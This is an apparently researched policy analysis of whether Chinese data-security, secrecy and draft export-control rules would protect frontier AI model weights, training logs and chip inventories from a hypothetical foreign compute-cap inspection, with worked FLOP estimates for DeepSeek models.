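The rules on work secrets mostly do not cover a private company's own files, but the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies to them directly. Zhong Lun's *China Issued Draft Important Data Identification Guidelines* quotes the law's definition of data, "any record of information in electronic or other forms". This covers weights on a server, training logs and even a paper list of chips. The grade given to these records determines what a company may do with them.

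### General, important and core data

Huld explains in *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of “Important” Data* that, under Article 21 of the law, the state grades data by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing it would cause. The article creates two protected grades, important data and core data, but describes only core data, as data that bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests.

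The State Council defined important data in the Network Data Security Management Regulations, which took effect in January 2025. The data must belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale. A leak or misuse must also be able to "directly" endanger national security, the economy or the public. A company could argue that if Washington learned how many chips a data center holds, the leak would not directly endanger China, because any harm would come from Washington's response, such as tighter export controls. A regulator could reply that almost any leak to a foreign government does harm through that government's response.

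The national standard on grading, GB/T 43697-2024, has applied since October 2024 and uses nearly the same definition. It adds the label "general data" for everything else, and a note that data affecting only the organization itself or individual citizens is generally not important. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, not mandatory. But Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes it as the framework that all sector regulators must follow when they build their catalogs. CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, translated its grading rules in 2024. They work like this:

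| What a leak or misuse would harm | Particularly serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core | Core | Important |
| Economic operation, social order or the public interest | Core | Important | General |
| Only the rights of organizations or individuals | General | General | General |

If an official judges that a leak would do even modest direct harm to national security, the official must grade the data as important, or as core if the harm would be serious. The standard counts effects on China's technological strength, key core technologies and AI security as effects on national security, so officials would probably consider harm to national security first when grading an unreleased frontier model.

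The standard defines core data more narrowly than this table does. Under the definition, the data must cover a field, group or region widely, or have high precision, large scale or a certain depth, and it must also be data that could directly affect political security. Few chip inventories would meet that test, though an official using only the table could still classify one as core data. No published decision appears to show whether officials apply the definition or the table to AI.

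The data grading system does not cover state secrets. Article 53 of the Data Security Law leaves them to the secrecy law, and Code of China's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024) shows that the standard excludes both state secrets and military data. Once officials have classified a file as a state secret, its data grade no longer matters. Until then, either system can apply, because the risk that a leak would seriously harm national security is a reason both to give the file a high data grade and to classify it as a state secret.

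### From a company's survey to a regulator's notice

A company usually makes the first judgment about whether its data is important data, using criteria that officials have written, and a regulator then accepts or rejects the result. For state secrets, an official makes the first judgment.

A national coordination office oversees the work, while sector regulators and regional governments write catalogs for their own sectors and regions. Under Shanghai's management measures, the city's regulators have companies in each sector grade their data against the relevant standard. The regulators then compile the results into a catalog and file it with the national office. Beijing's management measures include an annex of reference rules for sectors whose regulators have set no criteria. Few finished catalogs appear to be public.

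The developer in the hypothetical inspection would start by listing all the data it holds. Under the procedure Huld describes, it would write internal grading rules, grade each item, audit the results and report them as a catalog, then repeat the process as its data changed. If a leak could do several kinds of harm, the grade depends on the worst one. As under the secrecy rules, combined data can be more sensitive than its parts, and the developer must account for this.

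AI developers count as software companies and commercial data centers hold telecom licenses, so both would normally file with the industry ministry's local offices. The ministry's rules, in force since 2023, require companies to file a description of their important and core data, including its source, type, volume, use and safeguards, but not the data itself. The local office has 20 working days to review the filing and must explain any refusal. If the volume of any category changes by 30% or more, the company has three months to update the filing, which a fast-growing AI developer could have to do several times a year.

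Finally, the 2025 regulations require the authorities to notify the company promptly of any data they confirm as important, or to publish the result. A commercial developer can therefore get an official answer about important data, but the secrecy bureau is not required to give it one about state secrets. According to Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026), many regulators ran identification campaigns in 2024 and 2025, and the industry ministry required submissions from companies. Some of the larger AI developers have presumably been through this process, but neither they nor the ministry would have much reason to publish the outcome.

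### What a company may do without a notice

The Cyberspace Administration made exports of ungraded data much easier in March 2024. Article 2 of its provisions on cross-border data flows still requires companies to identify and report important data. But if no department or region has told a company that its data is important, or publicly announced that it is, the company doesn't have to apply for an export security assessment on that ground. The 2025 regulations repeat this rule, which gives it a higher legal rank.

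Huld overstates the effect by writing that data no regulator has identified will not count as important. The rule removes the duty to apply for an assessment, but a company still has to look for important data and report what it finds. The 2025 version describes a company that has identified and reported its data under the rules and has received no notice. A developer that never surveyed its data would therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption than one that reported and received no notice.

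No public national catalog appears to name model weights, training logs or chip inventories. A developer that has completed its survey, received no notice and works in a city with no relevant list could therefore send a compute log abroad without the assessment for important data. It would still have to follow the rules on personal information, state secrets and technology exports, and would need separate approval to give even general data to a foreign law-enforcement body. Regulators can also issue a notice at any time, so a log might stop being exportable during an inspection.

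Some published lists don't help identify important data. A 2025 list for credit-reporting companies, hosted online by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), defines their important data as whatever regulators have identified as important, by notice or publication.

### Which parts of the national standard could cover AI?

Appendix G of the standard lists eighteen factors for identifying important data. A company applies them together with the harm test in the table, so matching one factor shouldn't be enough by itself. The appendix makes this less clear by ending with a statement that data with any one of the factors can be identified as important.

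Factor f is the one that most obviously applies to frontier AI. It covers data that concerns China's scientific and technological strength, affects its international competitiveness or relates to export-controlled items. Its examples include source code, circuit layouts, technical plans, "important parameters", experimental data and test reports. Linklaters' *China: Guidelines on data classification and important data identification adopted* reads the source code and parameters as those of export-controlled items. On that reading, a developer's source code and parameters are covered only if the technology is export-controlled. CISTEC's translation also allows a wider reading, in which they can be covered simply because they concern China's technological strength. The difference would matter less if the proposed AI additions to the export catalog took effect.

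For data centers, the clearest factor is g, which concerns critical information infrastructure, meaning the networks and systems that Chinese authorities designate as vital to security, the economy or public services. It covers asset information on core hardware and software, the state of the supply chain, system configurations, network layouts, maintenance records and audit logs that someone could use in a cyberattack. An inspector would request nearly the same information. But factor g applies only to designated infrastructure, which may not include an ordinary commercial cluster.

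Factor l could apply to any operator that holds restricted American chips. It covers data that a foreign government could use to impose discriminatory bans or restrictions on China, such as data on the trade in "special items" and on the deployment, use and maintenance of "special equipment". Washington could use the chips' serial numbers to tighten its export controls, which Beijing calls discriminatory. However, the factor concerns overseas interests and international trade, and its drafters may not have had data centers in mind.

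Two other factors are vaguer. Factor o covers unpublished statistics and the trade secrets of "key enterprises" if they bear on industrial competitiveness, among other things. A national AI champion could fit that description, despite the note that data affecting only the company is generally not important. Factor q covers data that could affect the security of several fields, including AI. Linklaters pointed out that the drafters added AI after an earlier version leaked in 2023. The drafters gave no example, and "AI security" might mean protecting models from theft, keeping them from causing harm or preserving China's position in the industry. Companies would therefore struggle to predict how a regulator would apply this factor, which it could cite to justify a decision it had already made.

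### The industry ministry's guides

Sector guides are supposed to turn these factors into rules companies can apply. Cory writes that the industry ministry published draft guidelines for industry in late 2024 and that they took effect in April 2025. On August 1, 2025, MLex's *China unveils new standards for identifying important data in industrial sector* (2025) reported that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Center, which works under the ministry, had released new guidelines. The center was probably circulating the ministry's standard rather than issuing a second one, but MLex's summary gives no standard number to confirm this.

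The ministry's guide is final. Beijing's measures cite it as YD/T 4981-2024 and direct officials to use it for electronics and several other industries. Like the national standard, it is only recommended, but a company that departed from it would have to justify doing so to the regulator that wrote it.

According to MLex, the August 2025 guidelines cover information related to AI security, data critical to industrial competitiveness, and core designs and source code for export-controlled technologies. They also set criteria for particular industries, including electronics, software and IT services. An AI developer would probably look first at the software criteria, while a chip designer would use the electronics criteria. A company that develops AI and designs chips would have to apply both.

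SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described a draft identification guide with more specific entries, including AI control programs, algorithms, source code, "training model data" and data-mining results, as well as the designs, algorithms and architectures of major computing equipment. Data that met any one of the draft's criteria counted as important. Beijing later used very similar wording in its own rules, so the final industrial guide probably contains similar entries, though the draft doesn't prove it. "Training model data" could mean either the data used to train a model or the data that makes up a trained one.

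Cloud companies also have to consider *Guidelines for Identifying Important Data in the Telecommunications Sector* (2024). It replaced a 2021 standard for basic telecommunications companies, essentially the big carriers, and its title refers to the whole sector. The telecoms examples in Beijing's reference rules are planning, performance, monitoring, maintenance and statistical data for important networks and information systems. If regulators consider an AI cluster an important system, its operating logs could qualify as important data even though they contain nothing about the model.

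### What the regional lists include

Since March 2024, free-trade zones have been able to publish "negative lists" of data that companies may not export without an assessment or another formal procedure. Reed Smith's *Data policies for free trade zones* counts ten provincial-level zones that have done so. DLA Piper's *China's free trade zone negative lists* (2026) calls the lists "the clearest and most actionable guidance to date" on important data. Tianjin organizes its list by themes such as telecommunications and strategic commodities, while Beijing's list has a section for AI training data.

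Beijing issued its current list on May 11, 2026 and extended it from the free-trade zone to the whole city. It covers nine sectors and 612 data fields, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026). The list's AI section, in Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, counts high-value, sensitive research and development data related to industrial competitiveness as important data. Its examples are algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, foundation-model data, data-mining results and test data.

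The notes to the section containing those examples limit it to exports of training data, which they define as personal information and important data within the sets of input samples that train machine-learning models. Source code is not usually an input sample, except for a model that learns to program, and a control program almost never is. Many of the examples therefore have little effect if officials follow the notes, but the section covers much of an AI company's research if they follow the examples instead. The drafters may have copied the examples from another guide without checking that they fit the definition.

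The list is more explicit about self-driving cars than about general AI. For cars, it names "algorithm parameters" alongside source code and training datasets, and its notes do not limit the parameters to input samples. The general AI section has only the vaguer term "foundation-model data". This difference suggests that the drafters didn't mean to include the weights of chatbots, but the omission is weak evidence because the list is so loosely worded.

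Beijing's reference rules are narrower than the list in that they mention AI training data, source code, key component data and control programs only if these may affect national security or the public interest, rather than applying a test of competitive value. They go further than the list on electronics, where they include the designs and architectures of major computing equipment and the domestic share of important components. If 15,000 of the 20,000 chips in the hypothetical data center were Chinese-made, anyone with the inventory could calculate a domestic share of 75%. The rules more likely refer to the share across a whole industry than in a single building, but an inspector with inventories from every large site could calculate the national figure too.

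No entry in the Beijing list covers an AI company's own chip inventory. The nearest entry, in the section on trade and logistics, covers customs data about leading companies in fields such as chip manufacturing and AI. This data counts as important data if a logistics company handles a quarter of such a company's import and export records in a year, or more than 1,000 of its declarations. A customs broker that handled all of a cloud company's chip imports could pass the first threshold with a few dozen shipments. The section applies to logistics businesses, so it would stop the broker from sending its files to an inspector without an assessment, but it would not stop the cloud company from sending its own ledger.

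The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* counted data about AI-related technologies on the export catalog as important data. The 2025 edition drops that entry and refers companies to the export-control and foreign-trade laws instead. But the reference rules still use data from the export catalog as an example of important data, so a developer can't assume an export license would be enough.

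A company that wants to use the Beijing list files an application with its district. If the data belongs to a listed sector but isn't on the list, officials tell the company that it may export the data freely, and the filing is valid for three years. If the list doesn't apply to that kind of data, national rules govern. National rules would probably govern a chip ledger, because the list's AI section covers only training data. The measures also exclude core data from the list, so a file that isn't on it could still be core data.

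The list weakens the protection that the March 2024 rule gives Beijing developers. The city has now published source code, test data and foundation-model data as important, at least in the context of training data, so a developer there can no longer say that no region has done so. A competitor in a city without an AI list might send the same file abroad without an assessment. Operators of critical information infrastructure have fewer options, because Shanghai Municipal Government's *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, for example, excludes them.

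MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 plan that lets free-trade zones and pilot cities specify restricted data field by field. The central government will also write national standards for identifying important data in manufacturing, telecoms and other industries, though the summary does not name AI as one of them. Cory argues that China's data rules put a growing set of duties on companies while preserving as much discretion as possible for the state. That argument fits ordinary trade poorly, because the March 2024 rule and the new plan limit what companies have to guess. It still fits AI fairly well, since even the most detailed public list has examples that don't match its own definition.

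### What companies must do with important and core data

Under the 2025 regulations, a company that handles important data must appoint a senior manager to be responsible for the data's security and set up an office for the work. The manager has the right to report directly to the authorities. The company must also send its regulator the results of its annual risk assessment. If it merges, splits up or goes bankrupt, it must report what will happen to the data.

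The company must also assess the risks before it gives important data to anyone else, including a business partner in China. The assessment covers the purpose of sharing the data, the recipient's trustworthiness and legal record, and the safeguards in the contract. The company must then supervise the recipient and keep records for at least three years. In the hypothetical data center, the cloud company and the developer presumably exchange operating logs every day. If those logs became important data, the two companies would need these controls for their own exchanges, even before an inspector arrived.

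Companies that send important data abroad without the Cyberspace Administration's security assessment face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million yuan in serious cases, and the authorities can suspend their business or revoke their licenses.

The rules for core data are stricter and less public. Under the industry ministry's measures, a company must go through a local review and then a ministry review before it transfers core data to another company or hires one to process it. Violations of the core-data rules carry fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan and possible criminal charges if they harm national sovereignty, security or development interests. If regulators treated training logs as core data, a developer could need the ministry's review before its cloud provider processed them.

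These duties give companies a reason to report as little important data as they can justify. Regulators have less to lose from labelling too much data as important, since companies bear most of the cost and officials would be blamed for a leak. Officials who want to keep foreign customers and investors may resist overclassifying data about car parts or clinical trials, but they would have less commercial reason to resist it for the logs of an unreleased frontier model.

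## Would the weights of a frontier model be protected?

The most direct evidence about model weights comes from export control rather than from secrecy or data law. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the export catalog. The official text, 商务部 (2026), lists the entries in an annex and assigns 23 of the technologies to AI, divided among large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public could comment until November 15. The figures below come from the October draft, which the ministries can change in the final version.

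The catalog is much older than the draft. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, contains the version that the draft would revise. The latest additions to that version concerned lithium batteries. The ministries first applied the catalog to AI in 2020, when they restricted content-recommendation technology while the US government was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The 2026 draft also covers trained models themselves.

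### What the draft would control

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the magazine 南风窗, goes through the AI and chip entries in detail. The main ones are these:

| Technology | Export prohibited | Export restricted (license needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data | Models trained on important data; weights and checkpoints of any model that took 10²⁶ FLOP or more to train, has 2 trillion parameters or more, or ranks in the global top ten |
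| Agents | High-performance agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work | Agents that pass any one of several tests, such as coordinating 60 agents at once or choosing correctly among 200 outside tools |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for linking, scheduling and keeping alive clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator cards, or for mixing chip types in them |
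| Chip design | None | Designs for advanced processors and memory, for example those made at 14 nanometers or below |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the prohibited model and agent entries in much the same way, but it translates core data as "national key sensitive data".

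The cluster and chip entries control know-how rather than hardware. According to 荣, a company would need a license to sell a Gulf customer the complete plan for a 10,000-card data center or the source code of its management software. The controls would not cover finished chips. The hypothetical data center has 20,000 chips, enough for the cluster entries to apply to its networking software.

Meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough to restrict a model's weights. The draft's compute threshold happens to equal the illustrative cap in the hypothetical inspection. If a real agreement set its cap there, a model that complied would not reach the export threshold for compute, and its weights could be restricted only because of its size, rank or training data. The model in the example has one trillion parameters and took about 7 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it would fall below both the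 size and compute thresholds.

The parameter threshold covers some models that take fairly little compute to train. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the compute needed to train them depends on that fraction. Training a two-trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The parameter threshold would still restrict its weights.

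DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) expects "more clearly defined" restrictions for Chinese companies. That description fits the two numbers but not the rank. A Chinese model in ninth place could drop out of the top ten within weeks if American companies released enough new models, and its weights might then not need a license. An unreleased model has no public rank, so its developer would have to run the benchmarks privately and guess where it would rank.

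荣 names several models that meet the thresholds. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. Of these four, ERNIE 5.0's weights would most clearly need a license, because Baidu hasn't released them and the draft excludes technology that is already public.

The draft has an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. China's commerce ministry said its draft follows common international practice.

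### How much important data is a trace?

The entries on training data exempt traces of up to 0.1%. If the ministries measure the limit in tokens, a developer with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens could include 40 billion tokens of important data, roughly the text of 300,000 books.

Quantity is a poor guide to sensitivity, though. The database in the Xue Feng case covered more than 30,000 oil and gas wells. At a thousand tokens per well, it would come to about 30 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the allowance. A developer could train on it, stay well within the exception, and still produce a model that could reveal the wells' locations. The exception would not help if officials treated the database as a state secret, as they did in Xue's case, because the published secrecy rules have no similar exception for small amounts of data.

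The result also depends on how officials count the data. Developers often train on their best data several times, so 8 billion tokens of important data read five times would use up the same 40 billion if officials count each pass. Developers also train in stages. If a developer trains a model on 40 trillion tokens of ordinary text and then adapts it with 10 billion tokens about the electricity grid, the grid data make up about 0.025% of all the training data but 100% of the second stage. A company that wanted to export the adapted model would use the first figure, while an official who wanted to stop the export would use the second.

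### Using a model abroad and moving it abroad

On the day of the announcement, the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained how the ministry would decide whether offering a model to foreigners counts as an export. The main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. For a restricted model, the answers sort roughly into three groups:

- Companies need no license to let foreigners use the model through an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests), an app, a website or an online software service. The same goes for lightweight versions that run on a customer's own device.
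- Companies can get an automatic license to release the model openly or to run it on their own cloud abroad. Automatic licenses would also cover technology exports for joint research with foreign resources and for work on international standards.
- Companies need an ordinary license for other deployments abroad, such as installing the model on a foreign customer's servers.

The exemption for lightweight versions is odd, because running a model on a phone abroad means sending its weights abroad. The ministry said that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, so it presumably regards a lightweight version as a product rather than as the technology behind it.

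A foreign inspector could therefore query a restricted model online without a license. The developer would need a license before an inspector could take a copy of the weights home, and the licensing procedure is designed for commercial deals. Under China's technology-export regulations, officials have 30 working days to consider an application, and the company may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party only after they approve it. If the inspector examined the weights on a computer in China, probably nothing would leave the country, because a trillion weights are too many to memorize.

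Xinhua also reported a promise of easier exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The promise covers technology that members need for capacity building, sharing technology and making rules together. Making rules together could conceivably include inspections, but only among members.

### The registration duty

Since October 16, anyone exporting a technology listed in the annex has had to register first on a commerce ministry website. The requirement lasts until the revised catalog takes effect and also covers exports that were under way on October 16. The exporter reports who is sending the technology, who is receiving it and in which country, what it is for and how much the deal is worth.

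The duty arises when the technology's owner sells it to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other triggers by notice. Showing weights to an inspector in a Chinese data center fits none of the listed triggers, but a sensible developer would ask the ministry before relying on that.

Announcement No. 48 requires registration but not approval, and the duty is the same for catalog entries the ministries want to prohibit and those they want to restrict. So until the final catalog takes effect, the announcement does not itself ban the export of a model trained on core data, although data law would. The ministry leaves companies to judge whether their technology is on the list. It said registration is meant to gauge demand for such exports and prevent risks. Registration also gives officials time to use their other powers.

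The registration duty fits open releases badly. A developer that publishes weights under an open license is licensing technology for use abroad, which is one of the triggers. But the developer must register a recipient, a destination and a price, and an open release has no particular recipient or destination and is free. The exclusion for public technology doesn't settle the matter, since it covers technology already in the public domain, not weights that a company has yet to release. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on October 22 that the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had become downloadable. Z.ai does not appear to have disclosed whether it registered first, which would show how the ministry interprets the rule.

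### Consultations and the Manus order

The draft followed several months of talks with companies, which began in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The commerce ministry led the talks, and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Two people involved in the discussions said the ministry had asked companies about limiting foreigners' ability to download weights while still letting them use the models, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

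TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that people in the industry had warned regulators against tighter controls, and noted that downloadable weights had helped Chinese models spread abroad. The government's public messages were also mixed. In July, while the talks were going on, People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) celebrated the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model and a new step for Chinese AI.

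The companies seem to have won most of the argument over open releases. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft excludes models that developers have already opened and gives future open releases an automatic license. Even so, a company would need a license from the ministry to publish a restricted model, which it could previously do without one.

Manus, a Chinese AI agent, became famous in early 2025. According to 荣, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was independent again.

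The registration trigger for foreign control fits this kind of deal almost exactly, and 荣 credits the case with pushing the export rules forward. The case involved technology developed in China, engineers who had left, and an American buyer, and officials chose to stop the sale through investment review. Nothing in 荣's account suggests anyone called the technology a state secret.

### Five sets of weights

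The status of weights depends on who made them, with what data and for whom. The table gives the likely result for five cases, as if the October draft were in force. All entries are inferences.

| Weights | State secret? | Work secret? | Important or core data? | Export-controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly released | No | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Unreleased, commercial | Probably not | No | Possibly important | Yes, above any threshold |
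| Trained on important data | Probably not | Only if a state body holds them | Probably important | Yes, above the trace limit |
| From a state-funded secret project | Probably | Possibly, after declassification | Data grades no longer apply once classified | Probably, but secrecy law would decide |
| Adapted for the military | Almost certainly | Possibly, after declassification | Ordinary data grades do not apply | Often, and sometimes prohibited |

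Openly released weights would not be protected, because neither the secrecy rules nor the draft covers what is already in the public domain, and a leak can do no harm when anyone can download the file. Some doubt remains about models whose licenses limit who may use them, since they may not strictly be in the public domain. The exclusion also covers only what has been published. Developers normally publish the final weights but not the checkpoints, which an inspector needs to rerun a stretch of training. If the model passed a threshold, the draft would restrict the export of those checkpoints even if the final weights were open.

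The unreleased weights of a commercial model are a harder case, and an inspection would probably depend on them. They would easily meet the competitiveness test for science and technology secrets, but officials have no express procedure for classifying them unless the developer applies. The draft is also evidence that the ministries do not already regard such weights as state secrets, because it is a public licensing rule that covers the weights of the country's best commercial models and sets lenient terms for several kinds of transfer.

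Data law is less reassuring for the developer. Once the catalog restricts a model's weights, they count as "important parameters" under the national grading standard, even if that term covers only export-controlled items. Adopting the draft could therefore bring the weights under data rules as well as export controls, with a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration that can take 45 working days after the agency accepts the application. A company that planned to use an automatic export license to put its model on its own servers in Frankfurt would then wait longer for the assessment than for the license. The exemption for data that no regulator has named would help only until a regulator notified the company.

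Weights trained on important data may retain some of that data. Researchers have repeatedly made language models reproduce passages of their training text word for word. A developer could test for this and show the regulator that its model does not reveal the data. Even if engineers found that evidence persuasive, an official would find it safer to give the weights the same grade as the data. If the training data include more than a trace of core data, the draft would prohibit the export outright, and the inspector's government would have no license to request.

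As Rong (荣) paraphrases them, these entries apply to models that "provide services" after training on core or important data, so they may not cover an unreleased research model. Officials are unlikely to accept that keeping a model in the laboratory makes it exportable, but a developer might still make this argument for weights that no customer has used.

State funding alone doesn't make weights secret. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public institute, has published the weights of several generations of its models. In a secret project, the funding body would have good reason to include the finished model in what the contractor must protect. If it didn't, derivative classification would probably still cover the weights, because a model that can output the text of a classified report has reproduced it.

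Officials can mark only the secret points in a written report, but they can't do this with weights, because what a model learns from one document is spread across billions of numbers and mixed with everything else it has learned. The only safe choice is to classify the entire file at the level of the most sensitive material used to train it. One batch of classified documents could therefore make a secret of a model otherwise trained on public web pages. At the middle level of classification, the file could stay secret for 20 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

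If an army unit took an open model and trained it further on its own manuals and sensor data, the original would stay public, and secrecy law could not retroactively cover it. The adapted weights would almost certainly be secret. So would any file that recorded only the changes, because anyone could add them to the public original and rebuild the military version. The draft would also prohibit exporting the adapted weights if the model were a high-performance agent built mainly for defense. A military model that only summarized documents might fall outside that entry, which covers agents, but its weights would almost certainly still be secret.

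The original model is more of a problem if it is commercial and unreleased. Derivative classification does not extend to the source material, so the army's version does not make the developer's own copy secret. But an attack that works on the original will often work on the adapted version too, and a foreign intelligence service with the original could practice on it indefinitely. The military would therefore have a sound reason to ask the developer never to show those weights to foreigners. The developer would then refuse the inspector on the basis of a contract or a telephone call, without a classification to cite.

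### Will secrecy follow?

Beijing may have considered how to protect frontier weights and chosen export control over secrecy. The October draft uses public thresholds and was opened to public comment, and its drafters say they listened to the main companies. The draft assumes that many transfers will go ahead. Global Times quoted Chinese analysts who argued that China now exports technology as well as importing it, and that companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules. Officials also used an ordinary economic power to stop the Manus sale.

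Officials have a practical reason to prefer export licenses to classification. Chinese secrecy law forbids connecting classified computer systems to the internet without the protective measures the state prescribes. A company that serves a model to millions of people keeps copies of the weights on many connected servers, some rented from other companies. If the weights were classified, each of those servers and every engineer's test machine would hold a state secret. Officials could write special rules to allow this, but in practice they would have to choose between keeping the model secret and letting it be widely used. Export controls let them keep the weights in China while the company continues to sell access.

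On the other reading, the draft is a first step and secrecy will come as models grow more dangerous. The ministry gave reasons that support this, warning that the most hazardous technologies on the list could help attack critical infrastructure and defense systems. The summer talks included the option of keeping the most capable future models in China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that government support had played a substantial part in the rise of Chinese open-weight models but was not guaranteed to continue. The government has valued open models for winning users abroad, but it may reconsider if a model can find serious flaws in the government's own networks.

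There is less evidence for this second reading, as one would expect, because a ministry has to publish an export rule for companies to obey it, whereas the secrecy bureau can list frontier models in a catalog that outsiders never see. The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence against this reading. It is still some evidence, because companies would have trouble offering their best models abroad if those models were secret, and several companies still offer theirs. Banning foreign access to a model also differs from classifying it, since every Chinese company would remain free to buy the model, while a secret is supposed to stay within a limited group.

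The first reading fits commercial weights better, at least for now. Models that never had a public version are more likely to become state secrets. For example, if a state laboratory trained a model to break into networks, nobody would lose customers by classifying it. A commercial developer could end up in the same position, without any change in the law, if it judged a model too dangerous to sell and offered it only to the government. The internet problem would then disappear, and the company would lose its main reason to resist classification.

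## Would training-run records be protected?

A developer could prove that it kept to a cap on training compute without showing anyone its weights, because most of the evidence is in its training-run records. But a single log can include both the date a run started, which is hardly worth protecting, and the source code that kept 20,000 chips working together, which officials could easily object to foreigners seeing. Whether the records would be protected therefore depends on which parts of the log an inspector needs.

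### How one number can answer the inspector's question

As a formula, the rule of thumb for training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token), and D is the number of tokens. For each token, the software multiplies every active parameter by a number and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backward through the model to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and this takes about four more.

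Suppose a developer trains a model with 60 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about a seventh of 10²⁶, which is both the hypothetical cap and the threshold in the draft export catalog. The hypothetical data center could do the work in 500 hours. The developer would have needed to train this model on about 278 trillion tokens to reach the cap, so the inspector can be fairly sure the run stayed under it without an exact token count.

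The formula should use only the active parameters, which are those the model uses for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the company's current models, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10²⁶ and wrongly suggest that DeepSeek had used about three times the computation the cap allows. For the same reason, the size that People's Daily Online reported for Kimi K3 isn't enough to calculate how much computation its training took.

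The formula also leaves out the operations a model uses to relate each token to earlier ones. These add up when texts are long, and DeepSeek trained V4 on passages of up to a million tokens. The formula doesn't cover work that the developer has to repeat, either. When V4's training became unstable, the software resumed from a slightly earlier point with a different method. Training after the main run is also left out. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. An agreement would have to specify whether training the specialists counts.

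Even if these omissions doubled the total for the 60-billion-parameter model, it would still be under 30% of the cap, so an inspector could accept a single figure. The declared run of 7 × 10²⁵ would exceed the cap if they added 50%, so an inspector would need a breakdown by stage.

The full log would be far larger than that breakdown. DeepSeek updated V4-Pro's weights after each batch of at most 94.4 million tokens, so a log with one row per update would have at least 350,000 rows. Each row might record the learning rate, the error and the cluster's speed. An inspector who read every row would reach the same verdict on the cap as one who saw only the total, but would also learn how to train the model.

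### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an earlier model, shows how much a Chinese company was willing to publish about a training run in December 2024. The company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. It reported using 2.788 million chip-hours in all, including 2.664 million for the main run, and estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. That figure excluded earlier research and test runs.

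In September 2025 DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on R1, a reasoning model it had built from V3 by reinforcement learning. In the supplementary material, the company put the additional cost at $294,000, for about 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, and acknowledged that it had used Nvidia's A100 chips for early experiments on a smaller model.

| | V3 (2024) | R1 (2025) | V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
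| Active parameters | 37 billion | 37 billion | 49 billion |
| Training data | 14.8 trillion tokens | About 800,000 fine-tuning examples, plus reinforcement learning | 33 trillion tokens |
| Main-run estimate from the formula | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Does not apply | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip | H800 | H800 | None named in the introduction or training setup |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million | About 147,000, on top of V3 | None given there |
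| Cost | $5.576 million | $294,000, on top of V3 | None given there |

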